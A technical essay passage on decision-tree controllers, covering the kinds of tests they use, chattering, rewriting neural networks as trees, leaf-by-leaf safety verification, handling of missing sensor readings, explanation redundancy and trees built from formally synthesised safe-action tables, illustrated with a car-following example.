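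An oblique test can follow the slope of the curve. The test "*d* < 2.5*c*" agrees with the curve at 0 and 20 m/s, and in between it makes the car brake earlier than necessary, by at most 12.5 metres. It is also easy to interpret, since the car brakes if it would otherwise reach the car ahead within 2.5 seconds. Using four bands, each with its own oblique test, reduces the maximum error to 0.8 metres but makes the tests harder to interpret. Between 15 and 20 m/s, for example, the test is "*d* < 4.375*c* − 37.5".

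An algebraic predicate compares any mathematical expression in the state variables with a constant. With one such test, "*c*² − 8*d* > 0", the tree matches the curve exactly:

| Tests | Leaves | Car brakes too early by at most |
|---|---|---|
| Axis-parallel, 4 equal bands | 8 | 21.9 m |
| Axis-parallel, 20 equal bands | 40 | 4.9 m |
| Axis-parallel, 4 best bands | 8 | 12.5 m |
| One oblique test | 2 | 12.5 m |
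| Oblique, 4 equal bands | 8 | 0.8 m |
| One algebraic test | 2 | 0 m |

However, the short test squares *c*, which removes its sign, so the car also brakes when the car ahead is 40 metres away and pulling away at 20 m/s. The designer has to add the test "*c* > 0" to prevent this, and a reader can easily fail to notice when it is missing. The same mistake would be much easier to spot in a list of speed bands.

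The savings are just as large in a more realistic model. Jüngermann and colleagues studied a cruise controller with 320,523 states, each consisting of the speeds of two cars and the distance between them. The tree had 869 nodes with axis-parallel tests and 369 when they also allowed oblique ones. With quadratic tests, 11 nodes were enough. One of these tests permits the car to accelerate for another second only if

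*d* + *v*²/4 + 3*v* − *u*²/4 − 5*u*

is at least a certain constant, where *u* is the car's own speed and *v* is the speed of the car ahead. The squares come from the two braking distances, so someone who knows the physics can derive the test and check it.

This advantage shrinks as the number of variables grows. For a heating controller with ten rooms, quadratic tests reduced the tree from 17,297 nodes to 49, but some tests had up to 35 terms. Jüngermann and colleagues concede that this tree is not particularly explainable. The number of nodes is therefore a poor measure of readability unless one also knows how long the tests are. A program can search for short tests, but a person still has to work out what they mean.

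### Jumps at a threshold

If every leaf names a fixed action, the action changes abruptly wherever two leaf regions with different actions meet. With a gap between 10 and 40 metres, the original car-following tree brakes when the closing speed *c* is just over 5 m/s and accelerates when it is just below. Suppose the controller measures ten times a second and accelerating raises *c* by 2 m/s every second. At *c* = 5.1 the car brakes, and *c* drops to 4.7. The car then accelerates for two steps, *c* rises to 4.9 and then 5.1, and the car brakes again. It applies the brakes more than three times a second while the gap shrinks by almost 5 metres a second. This rapid switching, which engineers call chattering, is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the brakes, although each decision follows the tree.

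One remedy, called hysteresis, is to use two thresholds, so that the car starts braking at a high closing speed and stops braking at a lower one. The six-leaf program with the mode variable already works this way, with thresholds of 5 and 0 m/s. Hysteresis requires memory because between the thresholds the action depends on what the car was doing before.

Another remedy is to put formulas in the leaves. The car could brake fully above 7 m/s and accelerate fully below 4 m/s. In between, it could adjust its brakes and engine so that *c* changes at a rate of

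2 × (5 − *c*) m/s per second.

The formula gives −4 at *c* = 7 and +2 at *c* = 4, which match full braking and full acceleration, so there is no jump at either end. The closing speed now falls from 5.1 m/s to 5.08 and then to 5.064 instead of swinging back and forth. The car can still approach at 5 m/s, which is too fast, because the formula smooths the transition but does not correct a badly chosen threshold.

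Explicit model predictive control uses trees of this kind. In ordinary model predictive control, the controller repeatedly computes the best sequence of actions for the next few seconds and carries out the first one. If the model and constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, the best action is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state. Explicit model predictive control computes all the pieces in advance. While the machine runs, a search tree with oblique tests finds the region that contains the current state, and the leaf gives the linear formula for the action. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

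Formulas also make the leaves harder to check. An assessor who wants to know whether the car ever brakes too gently has to find the smallest braking force in the region. For a linear formula on a bounded box, checking the corners is enough, but a nonlinear formula may have its minimum anywhere in the box. The designer must also make sure that neighbouring formulas agree where their regions meet, or the braking force will again jump at the boundary.

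### Rules that need many leaves

Some simple rules need enormous trees even if all the inputs are yes/no answers. The standard example is parity, where the output is "yes" if an odd number of the *n* inputs are "yes". Suppose a path through the tree reaches a leaf without testing one of the inputs. Flipping that input changes the correct output but leads to the same leaf, so the tree must be wrong in one of the two cases. A correct tree therefore tests all *n* inputs on every path, so each leaf covers exactly one combination of inputs and the tree has 2ⁿ leaves, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a million for twenty.

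Few machines need to compute parity, but majority votes among sensors cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose a car brakes when most of its obstacle sensors report an obstacle. A tree can test one sensor after another and stop as soon as the majority is certain. It has 6 leaves for three sensors, 20 for five and 70 for seven, because the same tests recur on many branches.

The usual remedy is to count the "yes" answers before the tree runs and give the tree the total as a variable. A single test of the total then decides the vote, and a single test of whether it is odd decides parity. However, the assessor must also check the program that does the counting. Decision diagrams are another way to avoid the repetition, because they allow separate branches to rejoin.

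A tree needs at least one leaf for each different answer the controller can give, so a controller with many different answers needs a large tree whatever tests it uses. Jüngermann and colleagues used this to calculate minimum sizes for trees whose leaves list all permitted actions. The tree for a helicopter controller needs at least 475 nodes, and the tree for a truck with a trailer needs at least 1,839. A smaller tree is possible only if the designer gives up some of the permitted actions. Ashok and colleagues note that in the worst case every state needs a different action, so the tree has as many leaves as there are states.

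### Neural networks rewritten as trees

Even some neural networks are formally equivalent to decision trees. Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) shows how to rewrite such a network as a tree that computes exactly the same function. The tree tests which units have positive sums, and once these are known, the network reduces to a single linear formula.

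For example, a small network for the following car could have two hidden units,

*h*₁ = max(0, 2*c* − *d*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *c* − 5),

and brake if *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ > 6. Two units can be active in at most four combinations:

| Is 2*c* − *d* > 0? | Is *c* > 5? | *h*₁ + 3*h*₂ | The car brakes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | never |
| yes | no | 2*c* − *d* | 2*c* − *d* > 6 |
| no | yes | 3*c* − 15 | *c* > 7 |
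| yes | yes | 5*c* − *d* − 15 | 5*c* − *d* > 21 |

The equivalent tree tests 2*c* − *d* at the root and *c* on the next level, and three of the four branches end with the test in the last column. With seven leaves, the tree is small enough to be useful to an assessor. With a gap of 1.2 metres and a closing speed of 3 m/s, the car needs 1.1 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, so it has to brake almost at once. But in this state, 2*c* − *d* is 4.8, and the path follows the second row of the table to a leaf that does not brake.

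The tree is still awkward to read. The test "5*c* − *d* > 21" combines the weights of both units and does not correspond to any distance or time an engineer would recognise. With more units, the number of such tests grows very quickly. Aytekin calculates that a first layer of 64 units produces at least 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 billion billion, although many are redundant.

Aytekin also trained a small network to compute *y* = *x*², a curve of the same shape as the car's braking distance. The full tree had 16 leaves. After he removed the impossible branches, five leaves remained, each with a linear formula. The network computes 0.55*x* + 0.09 for *x* between 0.32 and 1, and 3.47*x* − 2.83 for *x* above 1. At *x* = 1, both formulas give 0.64 instead of 1. If the curve were a braking distance, the network would dangerously underestimate it here, and the tree makes this error easy to find.

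Removing impossible branches makes the tree much smaller than the figure of 2⁶⁴ suggests. Each unit in the first layer divides the states along a straight line or plane, and with two state variables, 64 lines cut the plane into at most 2,081 regions. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build only the branches that some state can reach. They prove that the number of nodes grows polynomially with the width of the network if the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed, but the exponent depends on the numbers of inputs and layers. With four state variables, the limit for 64 units in one layer rises to 679,121 regions, which a verification program can manage but is far too many for a person to inspect.

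The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit and three possible actions, and its tree has three leaves. The tree selects action 1 if a certain input *x*₁ is at most 0, action 1 again if *x*₁ is between 0 and 0.001, and action 3 otherwise. A reader can see from the tree that the network never selects action 2 and that a single test would be enough. Readers are unlikely to notice such things in a tree with thousands of leaves.

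The network is compact because the same units are used for every leaf of the equivalent tree. According to Jaakkola and Lee's *Locally Constant Networks*, *M* units can represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Converting the network into a tree loses this compactness, because the tree spells out every combination separately. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method of exact conversion, but warns that the resulting trees are "possibly too complex to understand". It therefore uses them to calculate how much each input contributes to the output. These figures are exact for the network, but they don't let an assessor trace which states make the car brake.

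Aytekin claims that a neural network with any activation function is equivalent to a decision tree, but for smooth functions the tree has infinitely many branches. A ReLU network has a finite equivalent tree, so if a safety standard accepted any controller in the form of a tree, a supplier could satisfy it by converting a ReLU network. Being a decision tree is therefore not enough to make a controller inspectable. A useful standard would also have to limit the number of leaves and the length of the tests, and require variables that mean something to the reader.

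### What the variables stand for

The condition "*d* < 10" is easy to understand because *d* is a distance. A tree could also decide directly on a camera image, but a reader would learn nothing about the road from a test such as "pixel 4,812 is brighter than 0.3". Designers therefore use other software to process the image and give the tree only the extracted quantities, such as the gap. Biggar and colleagues also define a decision tree's inputs this way, leaving computer vision and other processing outside the tree. They warn that the results of this processing may not represent the real world correctly.

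An error in the software that supplies a tree's inputs can make a correct tree choose the wrong action. Suppose the car ahead is 12 metres away and the closing speed is 8 m/s, but the vision software reports a gap of 60 metres. The car-following tree then selects "coast", which would be right at 60 metres. Inspecting only the tree would not reveal the error. An assessor also has to check how accurate each variable is and whether it represents what the rule needs, which the wheel load at Warsaw did not.

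If the error has a known limit, the designer can build it into the thresholds. Suppose the reported gap is never more than 2 metres off. To brake at every true gap under 10 metres, the car must brake whenever the reported gap is under 12 metres, so it will sometimes brake unnecessarily, at a true gap of up to almost 14 metres. The designer also needs measurements showing that the 2-metre limit holds, which a radar manufacturer may be able to supply. But if the vision software fails to detect a dark car at night and reports an empty road, the error may be a hundred metres or more, and no reasonable threshold can compensate.

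## Checking a decision tree leaf by leaf

If the measurements are right, an assessor can determine with certainty whether a decision tree meets an input-output requirement by making one comparison per leaf, because the leaf regions cover every state.

### The procedure on the car-following tree

The check takes four steps:

1. List the leaves.
2. Combine the tests on the path to each leaf, which gives the leaf region.
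3. Find the part of each leaf region that the requirement covers.
4. If that part is not empty, compare the leaf's action with the required one.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a mechanical way to carry out step 2. At the root, the region is a box with no limits. Each axis-parallel test changes one limit of one variable. On the way to leaf 2 of the car-following tree, failing "*d* < 10" sets the lower limit of the gap to 10 metres. Passing "*c* > 5" sets the lower limit of the closing speed to 5 m/s, and passing "*d* < 40" sets the upper limit of the gap to 40 metres. If a lower limit rises above the upper limit for the same variable, the region is empty and no state can reach the leaf.

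Suppose the requirement is "brake when the gap is under 20 metres and the closing speed is over 2 m/s". The check gives one row per leaf:

| Leaf | Leaf region | Part that the requirement covers | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* < 10 | *d* < 10, *c* > 2 | brake | passes |
| 2 | 10 ≤ *d* < 40, *c* > 5 | 10 ≤ *d* < 20, *c* > 5 | brake | passes |
| 3 | *d* ≥ 40, *c* > 5 | none | coast | passes |
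| 4 | *d* ≥ 10, *c* ≤ 5 | 10 ≤ *d* < 20, 2 < *c* ≤ 5 | accelerate | fails |

The tree fails the requirement in exactly the states given in the last row. One of them is *d* = 19 and *c* = 4, where the car in the earlier run accelerated after a second of braking.

A tester could easily have missed this fault. One test run per leaf executes every line of the program, a kind of coverage that some software standards require. But a test of leaf 4 with a gap of 60 metres and a closing speed of zero would pass.

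The same procedure works for a permissive controller, except that every action a leaf allows must meet the requirement, because the machine may take any of them. Passing the check does not prove closed-loop safety for either kind of controller, because the requirement concerns one decision at a time.

### Repairing the leaf

The engineer can repair the tree by replacing leaf 4 with two more tests and three new leaves:

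```
if d < 10:
    brake
else if c > 5:
    if d < 40:
        brake
    else:
        coast
else if d < 20:
    if c > 2:
        brake
    else:
        accelerate
else:
    accelerate
```

The tree now has six leaves. A state reaches the new tests only if it would have reached leaf 4 before, so leaves 1, 2 and 3 keep their regions and actions. Within the old leaf 4, the action changes only where the gap is at least 10 but under 20 metres and the closing speed is over 2 but no more than 5 m/s. An assessor who approved the old tree therefore has to check only the three leaves that replaced leaf 4. An engineer who retrains a neural network to correct one mistake can't assume that its other outputs are unchanged, because the same weights affect the output in many other states.

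The repair can still have side effects in the closed loop. With gaps between 10 and 20 metres, the chattering described earlier now occurs at a closing speed of 2 m/s instead of 5 m/s.

An engineer can also put a repair at the top of the tree. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama found a region where a tree for a simplified version of Pong made a bad move, and they added a top-level node that selects a safer one. For the car, an engineer could put the rule "if *d* < 20 and *c* > 2, brake" in front of the original tree, and the combined tree would produce the same actions as the six-leaf version. But a rule at the top can take states from every leaf below it. This one takes some from leaves 1, 2 and 4, so the assessor has to work out those three regions again.

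No repair helps if two requirements contradict each other. Suppose someone worried about rear-end collisions adds "never brake when the gap is over 15 metres and the closing speed is under 3 m/s". The two requirements overlap for gaps between 15 and 20 metres and closing speeds between 2 and 3 m/s, where the car would have to both brake and not brake. An assessor can find such conflicts by intersecting the requirements before looking at any tree.

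### Reasoning backwards from an action

The check so far runs from states to actions. After an accident, or when looking for possible causes of one, an engineer needs to go the other way and ask which states produce a given action. In a decision tree, the answer is the list of all paths that end in that action. The repaired tree brakes if

(*d* < 10) or (*d* ≥ 10 and *c* > 5 and *d* < 40) or (*d* ≥ 10 and *c* ≤ 5 and *d* < 20 and *c* > 2).

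Logicians call an "or" of "ands" like this one disjunctive normal form. According to *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025), converting a binary decision tree into this form takes time proportional to the tree's size. Fault trees also consist of "or" and "and" gates, so a safety engineer can copy the formula into a fault tree almost unchanged.

Take the unwanted event "the car does not brake, although the true gap is 15 metres and the true closing speed is 8 m/s". The repaired tree has three leaves that do not brake. If the software runs correctly, the car can only end up in one of them because the sensors report a wrong state:

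| Leaf that does not brake | Sensor error needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| *d* ≥ 40, *c* > 5 (coast) | gap at least 25 m too high |
| 10 ≤ *d* < 20, *c* ≤ 2 (accelerate) | closing speed at least 6 m/s too low |
| *d* ≥ 20, *c* ≤ 5 (accelerate) | gap at least 5 m too high and closing speed at least 3 m/s too low |

Either of two large errors is enough on its own. The last row requires two errors at once, but both can be much smaller. They can also have a common cause, such as the radar locking on to a different car further ahead. The engineer then adds branches for failures outside the tree, such as worn brakes or a computer that has stopped.

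Harper and Winfield wanted this kind of tracing in 2006. Tracing is harder if the tree has memory. In the version with the mode variable *m*, a path may include the test "*m* = 1". The engineer then has to find out which leaf set *m* to 1 at an earlier step, and how the car got there.

### Missing and invalid readings

In the table of leaf regions, a failed test "*d* < 10" becomes "*d* ≥ 10", which is correct only if *d* is a number. In C and most other programming languages, a missing measurement often appears as NaN ("not a number"), and every comparison of NaN with a threshold is false. A state with a missing gap therefore fails both "*d* < 10" and "*d* ≥ 10".

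If the radar loses the gap, the car-following tree therefore never brakes. The first test is false, so the action depends on the closing speed. Above 5 m/s, the test "*d* < 40" is also false and the car coasts. At 5 m/s or less, it accelerates. The repaired tree does the same, because its new test "*d* < 20" is also false. A missing closing speed is not much better, since the car then accelerates at every gap of 10 metres or more.

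The order and direction of the tests decide what happens to a missing value. In the trees that Chen and colleagues study, a state goes left if its value is at most the threshold and right otherwise. A state with no valid values would go right at every node and arrive at the rightmost leaf, whatever action that leaf happens to contain. An engineer can use this by arranging the conditions so that the safest action comes last:

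```
if d >= 40 and c > 5:
    coast
else if d >= 20 and c <= 5:
    accelerate
else if d >= 10 and c <= 2:
    accelerate
else:
    brake
```

For all valid numbers, this program selects the same action as the repaired tree. If either measurement is missing, all three conditions are false and the car brakes. An explicit test for missing values at the root would have the same effect and be easier for a reader to notice. However, if the radar drops out for a tenth of a second when the motorway ahead is clear, hard braking could endanger the car behind. The designer might prefer the car to keep using the last valid reading for a moment and then slow down gently.

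Some sensors report a failure as an ordinary number, which a test for NaN cannot detect. If a radar sends −1 when it finds no target, the car brakes on an empty road. If it sends 999, the car coasts or accelerates even when the radar has failed with another car just ahead. A frozen sensor that repeats "60 metres" is worse, because the value is plausible. The assessor needs the sensor's documentation to learn which of these cases can occur, and should then follow each one through the tree as if it were a real state.

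### How the work grows

When the requirement is itself a box, step 3 compares two intervals for each variable, so the total number of comparisons is at most the number of leaves times the number of variables. The car's repaired tree needs 12 comparisons. A tree with 10,000 leaves and ten variables needs 100,000, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Calculating the leaf regions takes similarly little work, which Chen and colleagues put at the number of nodes times the number of variables.

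Their paper is about robustness, the requirement that small changes in the state should not change the action. For each leaf with a different action, they calculate how far each variable would have to move to enter that leaf's box and keep the largest of these distances. The smallest result over all such leaves is the margin. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 7 m/s, the car brakes. It would coast if the gap were 10 metres larger and accelerate if the closing speed were 2 m/s lower, so the margin is 2. As long as the gap reading is off by less than 2 metres and the speed reading by less than 2 m/s, the car still brakes. (The method treats a metre and a metre per second as equal, so a designer should rescale the variables if the sensors differ in accuracy.)

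Oblique tests take more computation to check because the leaf regions are no longer boxes. For each leaf, the assessor's software has to find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under a set of linear limits. This is a linear program, and fast methods exist for solving it. Algebraic tests such as "*c*² − 8*d* > 0" lead to nonlinear problems, for which no method is fast in general.

The check becomes much harder if the controller is an ensemble of trees. Each state then reaches one leaf in every tree, and the action depends on the combination. Ten trees with four leaves each have about a million combinations (4¹⁰), although many are impossible because their leaves' boxes do not overlap. Chen and colleagues cite earlier proofs that verifying robustness is NP-complete for both tree ensembles and ReLU neural networks, so no known method is always fast. *A Review of Formal Methods applied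 to Machine Learning* (2021) says that one exact method can be impractically slow for ensembles with many trees or many inputs.

These results describe the worst case. For an ensemble of *K* trees with at most *n* leaves each and *k* variables, Chen and colleagues prove that the work grows no faster than the smaller of

*n*ᴷ and (2*Kn*)ᵏ.

With 100 trees of four leaves each, the first expression is 4¹⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. But if the trees use only the gap and the closing speed, the second is 800², or 640,000. So a computer could check a large ensemble for the following car, even though no person could follow its decisions. For problems with many variables, Chen and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the margin instead of its exact value. On an ensemble of 200 trees that recognises handwritten digits, this took 12.6 seconds per image, while an exact method took about ten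 minutes.

Another option is to build ensembles that are easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) defines a restricted class called large-spread ensembles, for which the time to verify robustness grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

Bastani and his co-authors compared a single tree with a neural network. Their tree had 769 nodes and played the video game Pong perfectly, using seven measured quantities instead of the screen image. Calculating the robustness margin took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. They also trained a network for the same game and ran a leading verification program on the same states. The program took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's margins were precise to within 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the network's. For a larger tree with 7,967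 nodes, the calculation took 36 to 40 seconds per state, so the time grew roughly in line with the number of nodes. Five states are a small sample, and verification programs for networks have improved since 2018. But the network's times varied by a factor of more than 50, which makes such checks hard to plan.

### A heating controller with 1,646 leaves

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) applies a leaf-by-leaf check to decision trees that control a building's heating and cooling. The controller's six inputs are the temperature of the zone it controls, four weather variables and the number of people present. Every 15 minutes it selects setpoints, the temperatures the system should heat or cool to. The building existed only in a simulator. It had five zones and a floor area of 463 square metres, and the simulations covered January in Pittsburgh and in Tucson.

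An and colleagues started with an existing controller based on reinforcement learning. It works like model predictive control, but it tries out random sequences of setpoints on a learned model of the zone temperature. Because the search is random, the controller can choose very different setpoints in identical conditions. At one time of day, the probability of choosing 15 degrees and the probability of choosing 22 were each more than 10%. The researchers therefore ran the search many times for each of many situations, recorded the most frequent setpoint for each, and trained a tree on the results. They drew the situations from past weather and building data with a little random noise added, since covering all combinations evenly would have taken too long.

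They then set three criteria for an occupied building, where the comfort zone in winter is 20 to 23.5 degrees:

1. If the temperature is in the comfort zone, the probability that it stays there must be above a threshold that the building manager chooses.
2. If the zone is too warm, the setpoint must be below the current temperature.
3. If the zone is too cold, the setpoint must be above the current temperature.

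Criteria 2 and 3 are input-output requirements, so a program could check them on every leaf. Unlike the car's requirement, they permit different actions depending on the exact state. Suppose a leaf covers zone temperatures from 17 to 19 degrees and has a setpoint of 18. It heats the zone at 17.5 degrees, as it should, but fails to heat it at 18.5. A leaf passes criterion 3 only if its setpoint is above the highest cold temperature in its region.

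Criterion 1 depends on how the building responds, which the tree does not model. An and colleagues estimated the probability by sampling situations and predicting the temperature one step ahead with the learned model.

| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Leaves corrected under criterion 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves corrected under criterion 3 | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability for criterion 1 | 94.6% | 95.1% |

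In Tucson, about one leaf in 19 would have failed to heat a zone that was too cold. The program corrected these leaves by changing the setpoint to the middle of the comfort range, 21.75 degrees in winter. This value is above every temperature that is too cold and below every temperature that is too warm, so an edited leaf always meets criteria 2 and 3. This repair is cruder than the one for the car because it changes the action across the whole leaf, including states where the old setpoint was acceptable. An and colleagues concede that the repair ignores the risk of heating too far.

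They describe the result as a 100% guarantee for criteria 2 and 3, but the algorithm printed in their paper examines a leaf only if its whole region lies outside the comfort zone. It would therefore miss a leaf that covers 19 to 21 degrees with a setpoint of 19, although that leaf fails to heat the zone at 19.5 degrees. The procedure described above avoids this by checking for any overlap between the leaf region and the requirement. The software may do the same, in which case only the printed line is wrong, but an assessor would have to confirm this.

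The figures for criterion 1 are weaker evidence. An and colleagues argue that looking one step ahead is equivalent to simulating a longer run, because a run that leaves the comfort zone must contain a last comfortable state, and the one-step check would catch that state. This is correct if the check finds no failures. If about 5% of states fail, the probability of failing during a longer run can be much higher. If each step had an independent 5.4% chance of failure, as the Pittsburgh figure would suggest, only a third of five-hour runs would stay within the comfort zone. Real steps are not independent, so the true figure may be quite different, but it cannot be calculated from the one-step estimate. That estimate is also affected by any error in the learned model.

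In the simulations, the trees saved 149.6 kWh of energy over the month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson, compared with the building's default controller. CLUE, the best earlier learning method, saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. An and colleagues summarise this as 68.4% more energy saved, which is roughly the average of a 15% improvement in Pittsburgh and a 121% improvement in Tucson. This percentage is relative to CLUE's savings, and the building's total consumption fell by much less. Comfort improved by 14.8% on average. A decision took 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 326 for CLUE, so a cheap computer in the building could run the tree. The results do not show how much the 88 edits contributed to these improvements.

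Few people would read a tree with 1,646 leaves, but a program did the checking and editing. The trees may have been larger than necessary, because performance stopped improving after about 100 training situations while the trees kept growing as An and colleagues added more. A tree trained on 100 situations has at most 100 leaves, which an assessor could read in an afternoon.

### Surplus tests on a path

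People often explain a tree's decision by reading out the path to the leaf. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 7 m/s, the path for the following car is "the gap is not under 10, the closing speed is over 5, and the gap is under 40, so the car brakes". The first condition is unnecessary because the car would also brake if the gap were under 10 metres. A closing speed over 5 and a gap under 40 are enough. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) calls the full path the direct reason and distinguishes it from a sufficient reason, which need not follow the path.

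Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, argue that such surplus undermines decision trees' reputation for interpretability. They count surplus variables rather than tests. A variable on a path is redundant if the other variables on the path guarantee the same result. By this measure the car's path has no redundancy, because both the gap and the closing speed are needed to guarantee the result, even though one of the two tests on the gap is unnecessary.

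They also prove that redundancy is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a car must brake if any of its ten sensors detects an obstacle. The tree has to test one sensor first. If it detects an obstacle, the car brakes. Otherwise, the tree has to test the remaining sensors in the same way. Whatever the order, even the smallest possible tree therefore has a path where the first nine sensors detect nothing and the last detects an obstacle, although the last reading alone is a complete explanation for braking.

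To measure how common the problem is, Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on 67 public datasets. Interpretable AI (IAI) is designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to six levels of tests. Incremental Tree Induction (ITI) is an older program that often produces deeper trees.

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with redundant variables, on average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
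| Share of all possible inputs that reach such a path, on average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| The same share in the worst dataset | 89% | 98% |

Both programs produced some trees in which more than 85% of the paths had redundant variables. Published examples of optimal sparse trees, which researchers had kept as small as possible to make them readable, also had redundant variables in 55% to 75% of their paths.

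Larger trees tend to have more redundancy. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), an earlier study, used the same two programs on a mortality dataset. IAI's tree had 56 paths, 8% of them redundant, while ITI's had 433 paths, 61% of them redundant. The 2022 paper includes a medical tree with a path of 40 tests, although five or six variables are enough to explain the result. Part of that difference is because a deep tree tests the same variable several times.

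Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their measurements support this when people read the paths without simplifying them. However, most of the datasets concern classification tasks such as diagnosis and lending, so the share of redundant paths in controllers could be higher or lower.

The surplus is also easy to remove. Izza and colleagues propose an algorithm that goes through the variables on a path one at a time. It drops all conditions on a variable and checks whether the remaining conditions allow a leaf with a different result. If they do, the variable is necessary and goes back into the explanation; otherwise, it stays out. For one path, the time is at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of variables. Processing a whole tree took 0.06 seconds on average for IAI trees and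 0.29 seconds for ITI trees, whereas IAI needed 70 seconds on average to train a tree.

This algorithm would leave the car's explanation unchanged, since it only drops whole variables and the explanation needs both. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) describes a further step that widens the range of each remaining variable as far as possible without changing the result. In the car's explanation, a gap of exactly 30 metres becomes any gap under 40 metres, and a closing speed of exactly 7 m/s becomes any speed over 5 m/s, which gives the short explanation.

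Izza and colleagues also calculate answers to "why not?" questions, which can be more useful to an assessor. The car at 30 metres and 7 m/s would have accelerated if the closing speed had been 5 m/s or less, and it would have coasted if the gap had been 40 metres or more. Each answer comes from a path with a different action, so there are never more answers than paths. An explanation of why the car braked must include at least one variable from every "why not?" answer. Here one answer involves only the closing speed and the other only the gap, so the explanation needs both.

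An engineer who wants to change the tree still needs the full path. Suppose the engineer reads "*c* > 5 and *d* < 40, so the car brakes" and wants the car to coast in all these states instead. Editing leaf 2 would not be enough, because a state with a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 7 m/s also fits the short explanation but ends in leaf 1, where the car would still brake.

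## Trees made from controllers already proved correct

A leaf-by-leaf check covers one decision at a time, so it cannot establish closed-loop safety. One solution is to first prove that a controller stored as a large table is safe, and then rewrite the table as a tree. The tree needs no separate safety proof if it only chooses actions that the table allows.

### Computing a table of safe actions

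Formal synthesis constructs a controller automatically from a model of the machine and a specification. Programs such as SCOTS and Uppaal Stratego work with a finite grid of cells instead of continuous measurements. If the specification is to avoid collisions, the algorithm starts with the set *W*₀ of all cells without a collision and shrinks it in rounds:

*W*ᵢ₊₁ = all cells in *W*ᵢ with at least one action that is certain to lead back into *W*ᵢ.

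The algorithm stops when a round removes nothing, leaving a set *W*. An action is allowed in a cell of *W* if it is certain to keep the machine in *W*. A controller that uses only allowed actions keeps the machine in *W*, so *W* is an invariant set without collisions.

Suppose the following car's controller chooses an action once a second and the car ahead keeps a steady speed. If the closing speed is *c* m/s, then in one second braking shortens the gap by *c* − 2 metres, coasting by *c* metres and accelerating by *c* + 1 metres. At a gap of 5 metres and a closing speed of 8 m/s, even braking shortens the gap by 6 metres, so the first round removes this state. At 15 metres and 12 m/s, braking leads to the removed state a second later and the other two actions are worse, so the second round removes the 15-metre state too.

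With cells 5 metres wide, the finished table contains these entries for closing speeds of 0 and 12 m/s:

| Gap | Allowed at 0 m/s | Allowed at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to under 20 m | brake, coast, accelerate | none |
| 20 to under 35 m | brake, coast, accelerate | brake |
| 35 to under 40 m | brake, coast, accelerate | brake, coast |
| 40 m or more | brake, coast, accelerate | brake, coast, accelerate |

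An action must be safe for every gap in the cell. At 12 m/s the car needs 18 metres to match the speed of the car ahead, so a gap of 19 metres is enough. But the cell containing 19 metres starts at 15, so the algorithm removes the whole cell. The proof requires this caution, which Harper and Winfield's stability procedure lacked.

### From the table to the tree

dtControl builds its trees with the same kind of algorithm that learns trees from data. If all states in a set have the same action, it makes a leaf. Otherwise it tries many predicates, keeps the one that leaves the two halves least mixed, and repeats the procedure on each half. It measures the mixture by entropy,

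−Σ *p*ᵤ log *p*ᵤ,

where *p*ᵤ is the share of states with action *u*. The entropy is zero if all states have the same action. Machine learning programs usually stop before that point, because a tree that fits its data perfectly tends to do badly on new data. dtControl continues until the entropy of every leaf is zero, so that the tree agrees with every entry in the table.

An assessor can check that the tree matches the controller's table without trusting dtControl. The table is finite, so a short program can run every entry through the tree and compare the answers.

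Synthesised controllers are often permissive, like the car's table. To keep all the allowed actions, dtControl treats each different set of actions as a separate label. Three actions can produce up to seven labels, and ten can produce up to 1,023. If safety is the only goal, the tree needs to keep only one allowed action for each state, and it can be any of them, because every allowed action leads back into *W*.

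The size of the tree depends on which allowed action it keeps for each state. Ashok and colleagues introduced a rule, MaxFreq, that counts how often each action is allowed in the current set of states and gives each state its most frequent allowed action. The algorithm then splits the set and counts again in each part. In the car's table, braking is allowed in every state that has an allowed action, so MaxFreq produces a tree with a single leaf that always brakes. This is safe, but the car keeps falling further behind.

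### Results for ten controllers

Ashok and colleagues tested dtControl on ten controllers in 2020. The last three columns of this table give the number of leaves:

| Controller | States in the table | All allowed actions, axis-parallel tests | MaxFreq, axis-parallel tests | MaxFreq, oblique tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 271 | 127 | 6 | 7 |
| Heating, two variables | 40,311 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
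| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 115 | 134 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 | 2 |
| Voltage converter | 593,089 | 136 | 5 | 5 |
| Heating, ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 | 10 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 | 12,611 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 | 80 |
| Vehicle | 48,018 | 6,619 | – | – |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | – | – |

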